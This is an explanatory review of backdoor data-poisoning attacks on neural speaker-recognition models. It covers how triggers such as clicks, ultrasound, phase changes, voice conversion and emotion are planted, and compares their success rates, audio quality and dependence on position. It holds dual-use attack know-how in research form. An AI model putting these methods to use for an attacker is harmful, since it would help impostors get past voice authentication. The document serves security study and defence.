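# Backdoor attacks on speaker recognition: how the choice, timing and speed of an audio trigger affect them

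## How speaker recognition works and how a backdoor gets in

Speaker recognition is the task of telling who is talking in a recording. Speaker identification decides which person on a fixed list is speaking. Speaker verification decides whether a voice matches one claimed identity, as when a caller gives a name and the system compares the caller's voice with a stored sample from the person named. In *VoxCeleb*, Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017) list uses including authentication in high-security systems, forensic tests and searching large speech archives for one person.

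Current systems do this with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights using example recordings. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training so that the model works normally on ordinary speech but reports an identity chosen by the attacker whenever a recording contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a separate sound mixed into the speech or a change to the speech itself, such as slowing it down, and even a slight trigger can outweigh the speaker's voice.

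### From a recording to a decision

Speaker recognition networks are usually trained on short crops of recordings. Nagrani and colleagues cut random 3-second crops from recordings that average 8.2 seconds, because fixed-length input is more efficient and random cropping makes it harder for the network to memorise particular files. Later systems use crops of two or three seconds. In each training pass, the network therefore gets well under half of a typical recording, and the crop can miss a trigger that fills only one short stretch of it.

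Next, most systems compute spectral features, which measure how much energy the sound has in each frequency band. The software analyses a window of about 25 milliseconds, called a frame, then moves the window along the recording, usually in steps of 10 milliseconds. Three seconds of speech give about 300 frames. Many systems then compress each frame to a few dozen numbers on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing. Other systems feed the raw waveform into the network and let it learn its own filters.

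The frame-level layers come next, and the x-vector system is the simplest place to see them. Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018), in *X-VECTORS*, describe a network whose first five layers look at each frame together with its neighbours, up to 15 frames in all, or roughly a sixth of a second at the usual step. Each frame $t$ comes out as a vector $h_t$ of 1,500 numbers. A recording of $T$ frames thus yields $T$ vectors, and the system needs one. It gets there by pooling over time, which here means taking the mean and the standard deviation of each number across all frames:

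$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t^{2}-\mu^{2}}$$

The order of the frames does not affect either sum. Pooling therefore discards when an event happened in the recording, apart from the short-range order that the frame-level layers have already captured, but retains how much of the recording the event filled. A 0.2-second sound in a 3-second crop occupies about 20 of 300 frames, or 7 per cent of a plain average, whereas an operation on the whole recording changes every frame.

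One or two further layers squeeze the pooled vector into the speaker embedding, the list of a few hundred numbers that represents the voice. For identification, a last layer computes one score for each person on the list and converts the scores into probabilities, and the highest wins. For verification, engineers remove that last layer after training and compare embeddings directly. If $e$ is the embedding from the caller's earlier sample and $u$ the embedding of the new recording, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them,

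$$s=\frac{e\cdot u}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert},$$

and the system accepts the caller if $s$ lies above a threshold. (Snyder and colleagues used a separately trained statistical scorer here; the plain cosine became common later.) The two tasks thus share nearly the whole network, and developers usually train it on identification even when they want it for verification. A backdoor planted with identification labels can end up inside a verification system that way.

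Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine callers. The standard measure of a verification system is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors at the same rate as it rejects genuine callers. At 1 per cent, a system wrongly accepts one impostor attempt in a hundred and wrongly rejects one genuine attempt in a hundred. On the VoxCeleb1 test set, Nagrani and colleagues reached 7.8 per cent in 2017. Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018) reduced this to 3.95 per cent in *VoxCeleb2*, using a deeper network and far more data. The impostors in these tests are other people speaking in their own voices, so a low rate is not evidence that a system can resist a deliberate attack.

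Two newer architectures turn up again and again as victims in the backdoor literature. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, kept the x-vector plan and changed, among other things, the pooling. Their network computes a weight $\alpha_{t,c}$ for every frame $t$ and every channel $c$ (a channel is one of the numbers in $h_t$), with the weights of each channel adding up to one over the recording:

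$$\tilde\mu_c=\sum_{t}\alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c},\qquad \tilde\sigma_c=\sqrt{\sum_{t}\alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c}^{2}-\tilde\mu_c^{2}}$$

ECAPA-TDNN lets each channel weight frames separately because the features that distinguish a person's vowels appear in different frames from those that distinguish their consonants. This should also help a short trigger, since a network that has learnt to respond to a brief sound could put most of a channel's weight on the 20 frames that contain it. ECAPA-TDNN also rescales its channels according to averages over the whole recording, which gives sustained changes a second way to influence the result. It produces an embedding of 192 numbers and reached an equal error rate of 0.87 per cent on VoxCeleb1.

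RawNet3 takes the raw waveform as input. In *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed spectral features with 256 learned filters, each spanning about 15 milliseconds and advancing about 3 milliseconds at a time, followed by blocks much like those of ECAPA-TDNN. With a shorter step than that default, the model reached 0.89 per cent on the same test. Attack researchers like to include RawNet3 because a trigger that works on both it and ECAPA-TDNN can't depend on one particular way of preparing the sound. The three designs date from 2018 to 2022 but are still the usual targets. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), for example, test their attack on all three in *GDBACK*.

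### Planting the backdoor through the data

A training set $D$ is a collection of pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a recording and $y$ its label, the name of the speaker. The attacker picks a subset $S$ of these pairs, applies the trigger operation $T$ to each recording in it, and replaces each label with that of one chosen speaker, the target $y_t$. In the notation of Xiong and colleagues, the poisoned samples and the set on which the victim ends up training are

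$$D_p=\{(T(x),\,y_t) : (x,y)\in S\},\qquad D_{\text{train}}=(D\setminus S)\cup D_p.$$

The poisoning rate is the share of samples altered, $|S|/|D|$. Nothing else changes. The victim runs the ordinary procedure, which looks for weights $\theta$ that make the total error of the model $F_\theta$ over all samples as small as possible, but that total now has two parts:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus S}L\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{(x,y)\in S}L\big(F_\theta(T(x)),\,y_t\big)$$

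Here $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The left-hand sum trains the model to recognise people by their voices, and the right-hand sum trains it to answer "target" whenever the trigger is present. *Speed Master*, a 2025 conference paper by Ye, Zhang and colleagues on speed changes as triggers, therefore describes a backdoor as "a multi-target learning task".

The network can learn both to recognize speakers and to respond to the trigger, mostly because the two tasks hardly conflict. The poisoned recordings come from many speakers saying different things in different rooms, but they all contain the trigger. Responding to it is therefore the easiest way to match the attacker's labels for all of them. Ordinary recordings lack the trigger, so this response doesn't reduce accuracy on them, provided the network can tell the two kinds of recording apart.

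Developers routinely add altered copies of each recording to the training data under the correct speaker's name, a practice known as data augmentation. Snyder and colleagues mixed in noise, music and background chatter, and Desplanques and colleagues also sped up and slowed down the tempo. The network learns from these copies to ignore such changes when identifying a speaker. Poisoning uses the same process to teach the network that one particular change, the trigger, does indicate who is speaking. If the victim's own augmentation happens to resemble the trigger, it will therefore partly counteract the attack. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) evidently considered this in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, where they note that their triggers, short clicking sounds, do not occur in the noise collection they used for augmentation.

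Their experiments also show that the attack barely affects the normal task. With a single target, they altered 0.85 per cent of the training segments. The resulting ECAPA-TDNN model assigned 97.49 per cent of the triggered test recordings to the target, and its accuracy on untouched speech was 92.14 per cent, against 92.17 per cent for a model trained on clean data. In another run, they used the same click for 20 different targets. The model assigned an average of only 5.08 per cent of the triggered recordings to the intended target, and 94.71 per cent to one of the other 19. This is what one would expect if the network had associated the click with all the target labels but could not distinguish among them.

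All of this is changed-label poisoning, which Fortier and colleagues call "dirty-label". The poisoned file has one person's voice under another person's name, so anyone who knows the voices can hear the mismatch. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the target's own recordings, so the labels stay correct and checking names against voices finds no mismatch. However, the network learns the trigger less strongly, because it can already classify those samples correctly from the voice alone. Xiong and colleagues cite clean-label work on speech recognition (turning speech into text), but their own attack changes the labels, like those of Fortier and Ye.

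### Who the attacker is assumed to be

Most of the papers assume an attacker who can only alter some of the training data. Xiong and colleagues let the attacker change a limited fraction of the recordings and their labels, with no access to the model or the training process. Ye and colleagues likewise rule out changes to the error function or the network's structure. The assumption is modest, and it fits a field that relies on data from elsewhere. Nagrani and colleagues built VoxCeleb without human annotation, using software that downloaded videos from YouTube and checked that the face on screen belonged to the named celebrity and that the lips moved in time with the sound. Those checks would make it difficult to add a recording with a changed label by uploading a video, since the video would have to show the target's lips moving in time with someone else's voice. An attacker who altered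 a copy of the finished dataset would bypass them.

An attacker who controls the training is much stronger than one who can only poison data. Ye and colleagues motivate their work by noting that customers increasingly outsource training to cloud providers and accept the finished model if it does well enough on their own validation recordings. A backdoored model is designed to pass this test. Besides poisoning data, a dishonest provider could change the error function, edit the weights, or try out several versions and deliver the one in which the backdoor works best. Ye and colleagues do not give their attacker these extra powers, so their results, if anything, understate what a provider could do.

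The victim may also download a model and train it only a little or not at all. In *MASTERKEY* (2023), an attack on speaker verification, the adversary can publish either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model on the internet. Downloading models is normal practice. Snyder and colleagues released a trained x-vector system along with their code, and Jung and colleagues promised the weights of RawNet3. Someone who publishes a poisoned model has had full control of its training, and the person who downloads it may have no training recordings to inspect. But the publisher loses control afterwards, because the victim may continue training the model on clean data.

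Some attacks require more access than this. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists one from 2023 that poisoned 10 per cent of the training data and half of the enrolment data, the samples users leave when they register. It succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but the survey calls its assumptions about access to enrolment data unrealistic.

### What the percentages measure

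Two numbers describe a backdoored identification model. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test recordings that it identifies correctly; many authors write "benign accuracy". The attack success rate is the share of triggered recordings from *other* speakers that it assigns to the target. If $N$ is the set of test recordings whose true speaker is not the target, then

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } N \text{ with } F_\theta(T(x))=y_t}{\text{number of recordings in } N}.$$

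Suppose a company trains an identification model on 1,000 recordings, 100 from each of ten employees. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, an attacker takes 50 recordings from the nine employees other than Dana, adds the trigger to each and relabels them "Dana". The set still holds 1,000 recordings, but 150 of them are now labelled "Dana" instead of 100.

The test uses 200 new recordings, 20 per person. A model trained on clean data identifies 190 of them correctly and the backdoored model 188, so clean accuracy drops from 95 to 94 per cent, which is unlikely to raise suspicion. The tester then adds the trigger to the 180 recordings that are not Dana's, and the backdoored model labels 171 of them as Dana, an attack success rate of 95 per cent. If the tester also included Dana's own 20 recordings and the model labelled them all as Dana, the rate would rise to 191 out of 200, or 95.5 per cent,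 although the attack would be no more effective. With hundreds of speakers, the difference would be almost zero.

It also matters how often the model identifies other speakers as "Dana" with no trigger present, since a model that did so constantly would score well too. Xiong and colleagues tested a backdoored ECAPA-TDNN on 1,000 untouched recordings from other speakers, and it identified 0.20 per cent of them as the target.

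A poisoning rate that is small across the whole dataset can be large within one label. Fortier and colleagues trained on 124,459 segments from 5,994 speakers, or about 21 per speaker. They poisoned 0.85 per cent of the data, or 1,062 segments, and relabelled them all as the same target. If the target had an average number of genuine segments, there were about fifty poisoned segments for each genuine one. A victim who counted the recordings under each name would have noticed the excess. The overall rate therefore measures how much data the attacker had to alter, but it is a poorer measure of how well hidden the poisoning is.

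### The recordings behind the results

Nearly all the experiments use one of three public collections. VoxCeleb1 holds 153,516 utterances by 1,251 celebrities, cut from YouTube interviews and similar footage, with background chatter, laughter and room echo left in. VoxCeleb2, collected in much the same way, holds 1,128,246 utterances by 6,112 people, about 2,442 hours in all, and researchers normally train on the 5,994 speakers in its development part. LibriSpeech is quieter. It contains about 1,000 hours of English read aloud for the LibriVox audiobook project, according to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* page, and Fortier and colleagues count 2,484 readers. It was made for speech recognition, but it also works for speaker identification because each file has a known reader.

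The choice of dataset affects accuracy even without an attack. Xiong and colleagues trained clean ECAPA-TDNN models separately on 3-second segments from 251 LibriSpeech speakers and 251 VoxCeleb1 speakers. Accuracy was 98.35 per cent on LibriSpeech's audiobooks and 75.09 per cent on VoxCeleb1's celebrity footage. Ye and colleagues report 94.49 per cent for a clean ECAPA-TDNN on VoxCeleb1, nearly 20 percentage points higher for nominally the same model and dataset. Results from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and only comparisons within one experiment deserve much confidence.

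VoxCeleb1 has a separate training and test split for each task. For identification, the same 1,251 people appear in training and testing, and the test uses one video of each person that was left out of training. For verification, Nagrani and colleagues reserved all 40 people whose names begin with E for testing, so the network is not trained on their voices.

Most backdoor studies work in the first of these settings, identification from a closed list, where, as Ye and colleagues note, the target is always somebody in the training data. The danger they illustrate, however, is that an outsider whom the system would normally reject is accepted as an authorised user. A closed-list classifier cannot reject anyone, because it assigns every voice a name from its list. Voice login usually involves verifying people who were never in the training data, so the attacker has no label to poison for the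 person they want to impersonate.

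## Types of audio trigger and what makes one work

An attacker who can poison training data must choose between two types of trigger. An added-sound trigger adds a separate sound $\epsilon$ to the recording $x$, producing $x+\epsilon$. A transformation trigger applies an operation $T$ to the speech itself, producing $T(x)$, so there is no separate sound to isolate.

*Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that triggers can also be sorted by their effect on the signal. "Perturbation" triggers disturb the recording, while "component" triggers alter one element of the speech, such as pitch, timbre or rhythm, and leave the rest intact. The paper classes guitar-style distortion as a perturbation, although it adds no sound. Sorting triggers by method has the advantage of showing what the attacker needs to set them off.

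### Added sounds

A steady tone is the simplest added sound. All its energy lies at one frequency, so it adds a spike at the same place in the spectral features of every poisoned recording. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2021 attack on speaker verification used a low-volume trigger of this kind. Networks learn such triggers easily, but people may hear them. In *Fake the Real*, Ye, Mao and colleagues built one for comparison by placing a fixed pattern in the ten lowest frequencies of the spectrogram, a chart of a recording's energy at each frequency over time. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, RawNet3 assigned 99.84 per cent of the triggered recordings to the target, but the predicted speech quality dropped sharply.

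Ultrasound avoids this problem because it lies above the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20 kHz. But a digital recording can only hold frequencies below half its sampling rate. Speech systems commonly sample at 16 kHz, so an ultrasonic trigger would be lost, along with everything else above 8 kHz, before it reached the network. Ye and colleagues, who used ultrasound as a comparison in their speed-change study, note that it needs a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, which lengthens training. At that rate the trigger generally works. Their one-second version succeeded 99.96 per cent of the time on an ECAPA-TDNN model trained on LibriSpeech, though only 85.33 per cent of the time on RawNet3. Unless the attacker can insert the sound directly into the file, the loudspeaker and microphone must also handle such high frequencies.

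Some attackers prefer sounds that people can hear but would ignore. DABA, an attack from 2022, uses music and everyday noises and selects the ones that work best. Another attack from that year uses birdsong. In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues tested DABA on four networks and two datasets and measured success rates between 96.43 and 99.48 per cent. They note that listeners can hear the added sounds, and in their tests DABA reduced the x-vector model's clean accuracy on LibriSpeech from 99.92 to 97.13 per cent. Honest users can also set off a naturally occurring trigger by accident, and if that happens often, somebody will notice that the system keeps naming the same person.

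Fortier and colleagues chose the clicks of pens, keyboards and computer mice because such noises are plausible in a real recording. Each click lasts 220 milliseconds and falls at a random point in the speech. Their experiments also measure the effect of loudness. They trained a single-target model on clicks whose level varied at random from 3 decibels below the speech to 3 decibels above it, or from about half its energy to about twice. They then tested the model at three fixed levels. The attack succeeded 84.83 per cent of the time at −3 dB, 90.31 per cent at 0 dB and 93.32 per cent at +3 dB. (They call these levels signal-to-noise ratios, which would normally make +3 dB the quietest click, but they explain their results by saying that louder triggers work better.)

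Each doubling of the click's energy thus raised the success rate by between three and five and a half percentage points. Keeping the level constant raised it more. The earlier figure of 97.49 per cent came from a model trained and tested only on clicks at 0 dB, and the varied-level model did worse even with the loudest click. However, an attacker playing a click in a real room can't control its level so precisely, which is why Fortier and colleagues varied it in training. The advantage of a constant level also shrank when they gave each of 20 targets its own click. At 0 dB, the average success rate was 75.40 per cent with constant-level training and 74.37 per cent with varied-level training.

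Fortier and colleagues describe the loudness result as a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness, but they measured stealth by clean accuracy, which hardly changed with loudness. Quieter clicks are plausibly less noticeable, but they report no listening test.

Clicks of equal length and volume can also differ greatly in how well they work. With 20 targets and a constant volume, the success rate of individual clicks ranged from 53.16 per cent to 93.32 per cent. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the network may treat weaker triggers as noise when it has many to learn. Each click also had its own target and its own group of poisoned speakers, so their experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the sound.

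### Changes to the speech itself

JingleBack, from 2023, passes the speech through electric-guitar effects. Huang and colleagues mention six techniques that the attacker can combine, including pitch shifting and spectral distortion. The attacker needs only ordinary audio software, but the result sounds processed, and Fortier and colleagues doubt that an attacker could easily explain such a sound in practice. There is little evidence on how JingleBack compares with newer attacks. Cai and colleagues list it among their six comparison attacks but give no results for it.

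Pitch boosting and sound masking (PBSM) combines both families. The attacker raises the pitch of the speech and inserts a short extra sound, relying on masking, in which one sound makes another harder to hear. Xiong and colleagues tested a version that raises the pitch by five semitones, increasing the frequency by about a third, and inserts a 100-millisecond sound.

Two other attacks alter the phase of the speech. Software can describe each short frame of sound as a set of waves, one per narrow frequency band. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the point in its cycle at which it starts). People are much less sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude. PhaseBack (2023) overwrites the phase in a few bands with a fixed value, while StealthPhase (2025) uses the phase of a reference recording instead. In the versions that Xiong and colleagues tested, the bands are about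 31 Hz apart. PhaseBack changes five of them, between roughly 30 and 160 Hz, and StealthPhase changes the top 150, covering everything above about 3.3 kHz.

ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector system use spectral features that measure energy and discard phase, so changing the phase probably affects them by changing the energy too. The attacker's software overwrites the phase of overlapping frames one at a time, then adds the frames back together. Neighbouring frames no longer line up, so parts of them cancel, which slightly changes the energy of the finished recording. Xiong and colleagues published spectrograms that fit this explanation for PhaseBack, which leaves faint local marks, but they found nothing conspicuous for StealthPhase.

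Voice conversion replaces the speaker's voice with somebody else's and keeps the words. Ye and colleagues used FreeVC, a ready-made system that can imitate a voice from one sample, to convert 1 per cent of the training recordings to a single reference voice. They gave these recordings the target's label. At test time, the attacker converts any speech to the same voice. The attack succeeded 99.94 per cent of the time on RawNet3 with VoxCeleb1, and every time on SincNet, which also takes raw waveforms, with the smaller TIMIT dataset.

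Ten listeners compared clean recordings with their voice-converted versions. All of them heard the same words in both and noticed nothing abnormal. Voice conversion changes who seems to be speaking, but the researchers did not report asking whether the two recordings had the same speaker.

Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBack*, used emotion as the trigger, without altering any audio. They took datasets in which people speak the same sentences with different emotions and relabelled recordings of one emotion as the target speaker. In principle, an attacker could then activate the backdoor just by speaking with that emotion, without any equipment. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack on ECAPA-TDNN succeeded 82.0 to 95.3 per cent of the time on English speech and 85.5 to 98.9 per cent on Chinese, depending on the emotion and the target's gender. The x-vector model was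 harder to attack, with success rates of 52.4 to 76.3 per cent on English. These tests were small, with only ten speakers per language, and success was lower still on a third dataset of 1,440 recordings by 24 actors.

Researchers have tried many other operations. Cai and colleagues mention a 2024 attack that uses the echo of a particular room. Other attackers change the audio's speed, fill a few hundredths of a second with padding, make the loudness rise and fall rhythmically, or delay some frequencies slightly.

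### Features that a network can learn as a trigger

A network can learn a trigger because the poisoned recordings share a feature that ordinary ones lack. A simplified calculation gives an idea of how rare that feature must be in clean recordings. Suppose that the attacker poisons a share $\rho$ of every speaker's recordings, and that the feature appears in a share $p$ of the poisoned recordings and a share $q$ of the clean ones. Now consider a training recording that has Ana's voice and also the feature. It could be a clean recording with Ana's label or a poisoned one with the target's label. Answering "target" is the better choice for the network only if poisoned recordings of this kind outnumber clean ones:

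$$\rho\,p>(1-\rho)\,q,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{q}>\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the feature must be more than 19 times as common in poisoned recordings as in clean ones. At 0.6 per cent, the rate Ye and colleagues used for most attacks in their speed-change study, it must be about 166 times as common. These figures are not exact thresholds, because real networks combine many features of varying strength, but they show why an attacker who can alter only a little data needs a very distinctive trigger.

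The results for emotional speech fit this account. Happy and surprised voices were generally the weakest triggers in the English and Chinese tests, and Schoof and colleagues presume that the networks failed to distinguish the two. If so, surprised recordings with correct labels would have counted as evidence against the "happy" trigger, and vice versa.

Neutral speech was one of the strongest triggers, which is surprising because people normally talk that way. This is probably because of how Schoof and colleagues prepared the data. They removed the target's own recordings in the trigger emotion, then deleted other recordings of that emotion until its share of the dataset matched the intended poisoning rate. When neutral was the trigger, the training data would therefore have contained almost no correctly labelled neutral speech. Clean accuracy was at least 86.4 per cent, but they measured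 it on the unpoisoned test recordings, which would also have lacked neutral speech. In real use, such a model would probably name the target whenever somebody spoke in an ordinary voice. The attacker would need to be able to delete recordings as well as relabel them.

A feature can be consistent across poisoned recordings in two ways. One is a shared pattern, which appears in every recording, such as the same click or, in PhaseBack, the same phase values in the same bands. The other is a shared operation, which the attacker applies to every recording but whose result depends on the speech. For example, raising the pitch by five semitones takes a voice at 120 Hz to 160 Hz and a voice at 210 Hz to 280 Hz, so the results share the kind of change but no particular frequency. This distinction is separate from the division into two families, since PhaseBack transforms the speech but leaves a shared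 pattern in it. Many papers call a trigger "sample-agnostic" if it is identical in every recording and "sample-specific" if it varies.

A shared operation should be harder to learn, because the network never receives the original recording for comparison and must detect the operation from the result alone. A pitch of 160 Hz is not enough to show that a recording was altered, since many people speak at that pitch. The network must instead detect something unusual, perhaps an unnatural combination of pitch and timbre, or traces left by the software.

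In the voice-conversion study, Ye and colleagues used three reference voices to plant backdoors in RawNet3, then tried to activate each backdoor with other material. Converting test speech with a different sentence from the same reference speaker worked 97.33, 99.75 and 92.33 per cent of the time. Converting it to other people's voices almost always failed, with a success rate below 2 per cent in ten of twelve combinations and a maximum of 12.13 per cent. Genuine recordings of the reference speakers never worked. The network had apparently learnt to respond to a particular voice as rendered by a particular program, since neither the reference voice nor traces of the conversion software were enough on their own.

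The amount of poisoned data a trigger needs is another sign of how easily a network learns it. Huang and colleagues compared five earlier attacks by the number of poisoned recordings each needed to reach its best success rate. On the ERes2Net network, voice conversion needed 300, PBSM 350, ultrasound 400, ambient sound 450 and a short noise at any position 550. The short noise probably needed the most because it fills so little of each recording. These networks were trained to recognise spoken commands, and the order might be different in speaker recognition, where pitch and timbre are themselves evidence of identity.

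### Success and sound quality

Attackers want their recordings to sound normal as well as to fool the model. Researchers traditionally measure speech quality with the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Most recent backdoor papers replace the listeners with software. UTMOS and NISQA are neural networks that predict the score from a recording, without a clean version to compare it with.

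Xiong and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of success and quality. They ran seven attacks, including their own GDBACK, on three networks and two datasets, poisoning 5 per cent of the data each time. The table lists each pair of success rates with LibriSpeech first and VoxCeleb1 second, and the mean covers all six results.

| Attack | Change to the recording | ECAPA-TDNN (%) | x-vector (%) | RawNet3 (%) | Mean (%) | UTMOS | NISQA |
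|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | – | – | – | – | – | 4.08 | 4.07 |
| PBSM | higher pitch, masking sound | 99.97 / 99.94 | 100.00 / 99.84 | 99.97 / 99.97 | 99.95 | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| Speed Master | slower playback | 99.93 / 99.72 | 99.63 / 99.34 | 92.59 / 95.95 | 97.86 | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| GDBACK | frequency-dependent delay | 99.70 / 94.66 | 98.71 / 97.82 | 94.89 / 96.24 | 97.00 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
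| PhaseBack | fixed phase, low bands | 99.12 / 95.13 | 96.75 / 95.83 | 91.33 / 65.34 | 90.58 | 3.92 | 3.78 |
| ASMA | rhythmic loudness | 97.83 / 91.71 | 84.53 / 81.59 | 61.27 / 84.60 | 83.59 | 3.64 | 3.97 |
| StealthPhase | copied phase, high bands | 73.87 / 59.42 | 87.71 / 62.49 | 77.32 / 95.73 | 76.09 | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| PaddingBack | 37.5 ms of padding | 82.97 / 70.84 | 72.17 / 76.22 | 25.56 / 64.10 | 65.31 | 3.99 | 4.04 |

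PBSM almost never failed, but its UTMOS score of 1.29 is close to the bottom of the scale, and none of its recordings scored above 3. A third predictor, SSL-MOS, scored 44.9 per cent of them above 3. These results apply to a pitch rise of five semitones, and a smaller rise might sound better but work less well. PaddingBack, by contrast, was barely distinguishable from clean speech on either measure, but its success rate ranged from 25.56 to 82.97 per cent.

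Among the six attacks other than GDBACK, a higher success rate goes with a lower UTMOS score, except that PhaseBack beats ASMA on both. This pattern would be expected if the changes that a network learns most easily also tend to damage the speech most. GDBACK does not fit the pattern, because its mean success rate is 97 per cent and its UTMOS score is only 0.05 below that of clean speech. However, Xiong and colleagues, who designed GDBACK, tried a range of settings for it but list only one configuration for each rival, whereas a fair comparison would have tuned all seven attacks.

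When a network has trouble telling triggered speech from clean speech, an attack can fail often and also lower clean accuracy. On VoxCeleb1 with ECAPA-TDNN, StealthPhase succeeded only 59.42 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 75.09 to 67.19 per cent. With RawNet3 on the same data, it succeeded 95.73 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. RawNet3 takes in the waveform, phase included, but access to phase can't fully explain the difference, because PhaseBack had its worst result with RawNet3 on VoxCeleb1, and StealthPhase did better with x-vector than with RawNet3 on LibriSpeech.

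The quality scores measure how good a recording sounds, not whether it would arouse suspicion. A keyboard click might lower a recording's score without making anyone suspect an attack, and a fluent recording in the wrong person's voice might score very well. Differences of a hundredth of a point are also meaningless, since GDBACK's output scored slightly higher than clean speech on NISQA.

### The same trigger in different laboratories

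The success rates in the table come from one laboratory. Some of the same triggers appear in the speed-change study by Ye and colleagues and the modulation study by Cai and colleagues, and the results don't always agree. The next table gives success rates on LibriSpeech, with ECAPA-TDNN first and RawNet3 second.

| Trigger | Ye and colleagues, 0.6% poisoned | Cai and colleagues, 5% poisoned | Xiong and colleagues, 5% poisoned |
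|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseBack | 82.36 / 88.25 | 65.76 / 82.56 | 99.12 / 91.33 |
| Speed change | 99.63 / 98.87 | 93.77 / 94.32 | 99.93 / 92.59 |
| Ambient sound (DABA) | 99.41 / 98.29 | 97.24 / 98.76 | – |
| Ultrasound | 99.96 / 85.33 | 97.70 / 93.21 | – |
| Rhythmic loudness (ASMA) | – | 95.75 / 96.62 | 97.83 / 61.27 |

Three studies report success rates of 82.36, 65.76 and 99.12 per cent for PhaseBack on ECAPA-TDNN. Poisoning rates alone cannot explain the differences. More poisoned data should help the attacker, but the study with the least has the middle result, and the two that poisoned 5 per cent are 33 points apart. The settings also differ, with Ye and colleagues placing the trigger in six low-frequency bands and Xiong and colleagues in five. Cai and colleagues do not state which bands they used. Unfamiliarity with the attack is not a good explanation for the middle figure either,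 because Zhe Ye, the lead author of the speed-change study, also led the original PhaseBack paper.

Even the ranking of the networks changes between papers. On VoxCeleb1, Ye and colleagues and Cai and colleagues found PhaseBack more effective against RawNet3 than against ECAPA-TDNN, by 13 and 18 points respectively, while Xiong and colleagues found it 30 points less effective. Together, these results don't establish which network is safer.

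The conflicting results for rhythmic loudness changes are more troubling because the stated settings match. Cai and colleagues, who invented the attack, and Xiong and colleagues both poisoned 5 per cent of the data and used three cycles of loudness over the same range. On RawNet3 with LibriSpeech, Cai and colleagues measured 96.62 per cent and Xiong and colleagues 61.27 per cent. The cause could be the choice of speakers, the target, the length of the segments or the training schedule, but the published figures are not enough to separate these.

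A low score that a paper reports for a rival attack is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between laboratories. On these two networks with LibriSpeech, ambient sound scored between 97 and 100 per cent in both studies that tested it, and speed change scored between 92 and 100 per cent in all three, although the poisoning rates differed by a factor of eight.

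## Where the trigger falls in the recording and how long it lasts

An attacker who submits an audio file can put the trigger at an exact point in it, but one who plays the trigger into a room while someone else is talking can't control exactly where it falls in the recording. The system controls when recording starts, perhaps at a prompt or when it detects a voice, and its software may trim the recording or cut it into pieces before the network receives it. A click meant for the end of a sentence could land in the middle of a word, or in a stretch that the software discards. *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a trigger that is played into live speech and designed to work wherever it falls.

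### Networks that learn a trigger in one place

How much the trigger's position matters depends on how the network turns many frames into one answer. In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) trained networks with a trigger in one position and tested them with the same trigger in another. The networks recognised words rather than speakers, using Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of single words. The trigger was a 7 kHz tone lasting 0.15 seconds, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the recording.

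Each network had two versions. One had a separate weight for every feature at every moment in the recording, and the other averaged the features before making a decision. Every experiment was run ten times.

In the larger network, the version without averaging responded to the tone only when it came at the same point as in training, while the version with averaging responded at all three points. This is because the version without averaging has separate weights for different parts of the recording, so the poisoned recordings train only the weights that receive the tone. With averaging, the tone contributes to the same average wherever it comes.

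Averaging helped the attacker less in the smaller network, where it removed layers that held most of the weights, leaving 25,962 of 321,962. When this network had to recognise 30 words, the backdoor failed even at the trigger position used in training. With ten words, the backdoor worked better at other positions than it did without averaging, but worse at the training position. Koffas and colleagues conclude that the network must be large enough to learn the trigger from a few poisoned recordings.

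They also tried image recognition, with a small square patch as the trigger, and averaging had little effect. The attack succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time when the patch stayed in place, but averaging raised success at other positions in only three cases, and only to 33 per cent. The layers before the average had apparently already made the features depend on position. They therefore call accidental position-independent backdoors very rare.

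The x-vector system, ECAPA-TDNN and RawNet3 all pool over time and have millions of weights, so they are more like the large network with averaging. A trigger they learn in one position should have a reasonable chance of working in another, although an experiment on spoken words can't establish this. The frame-level layers before pooling also respond to the sound around the trigger. A click in a pause and the same click over a vowel produce different frame vectors, and averaging doesn't make them equal. For these networks, moving the trigger probably matters mostly because it changes the speech that accompanies it.

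### Training for every position

The obvious remedy is to vary the position during training. Shi and colleagues insert the trigger at randomly generated times and optimise the trigger and the network together. In outline, if $\epsilon_\tau$ is the trigger starting at time $\tau$, the training looks for network weights $\theta$ and a trigger $\epsilon$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,L\big(F_\theta(x+\epsilon_\tau),\,y_t\big),$$

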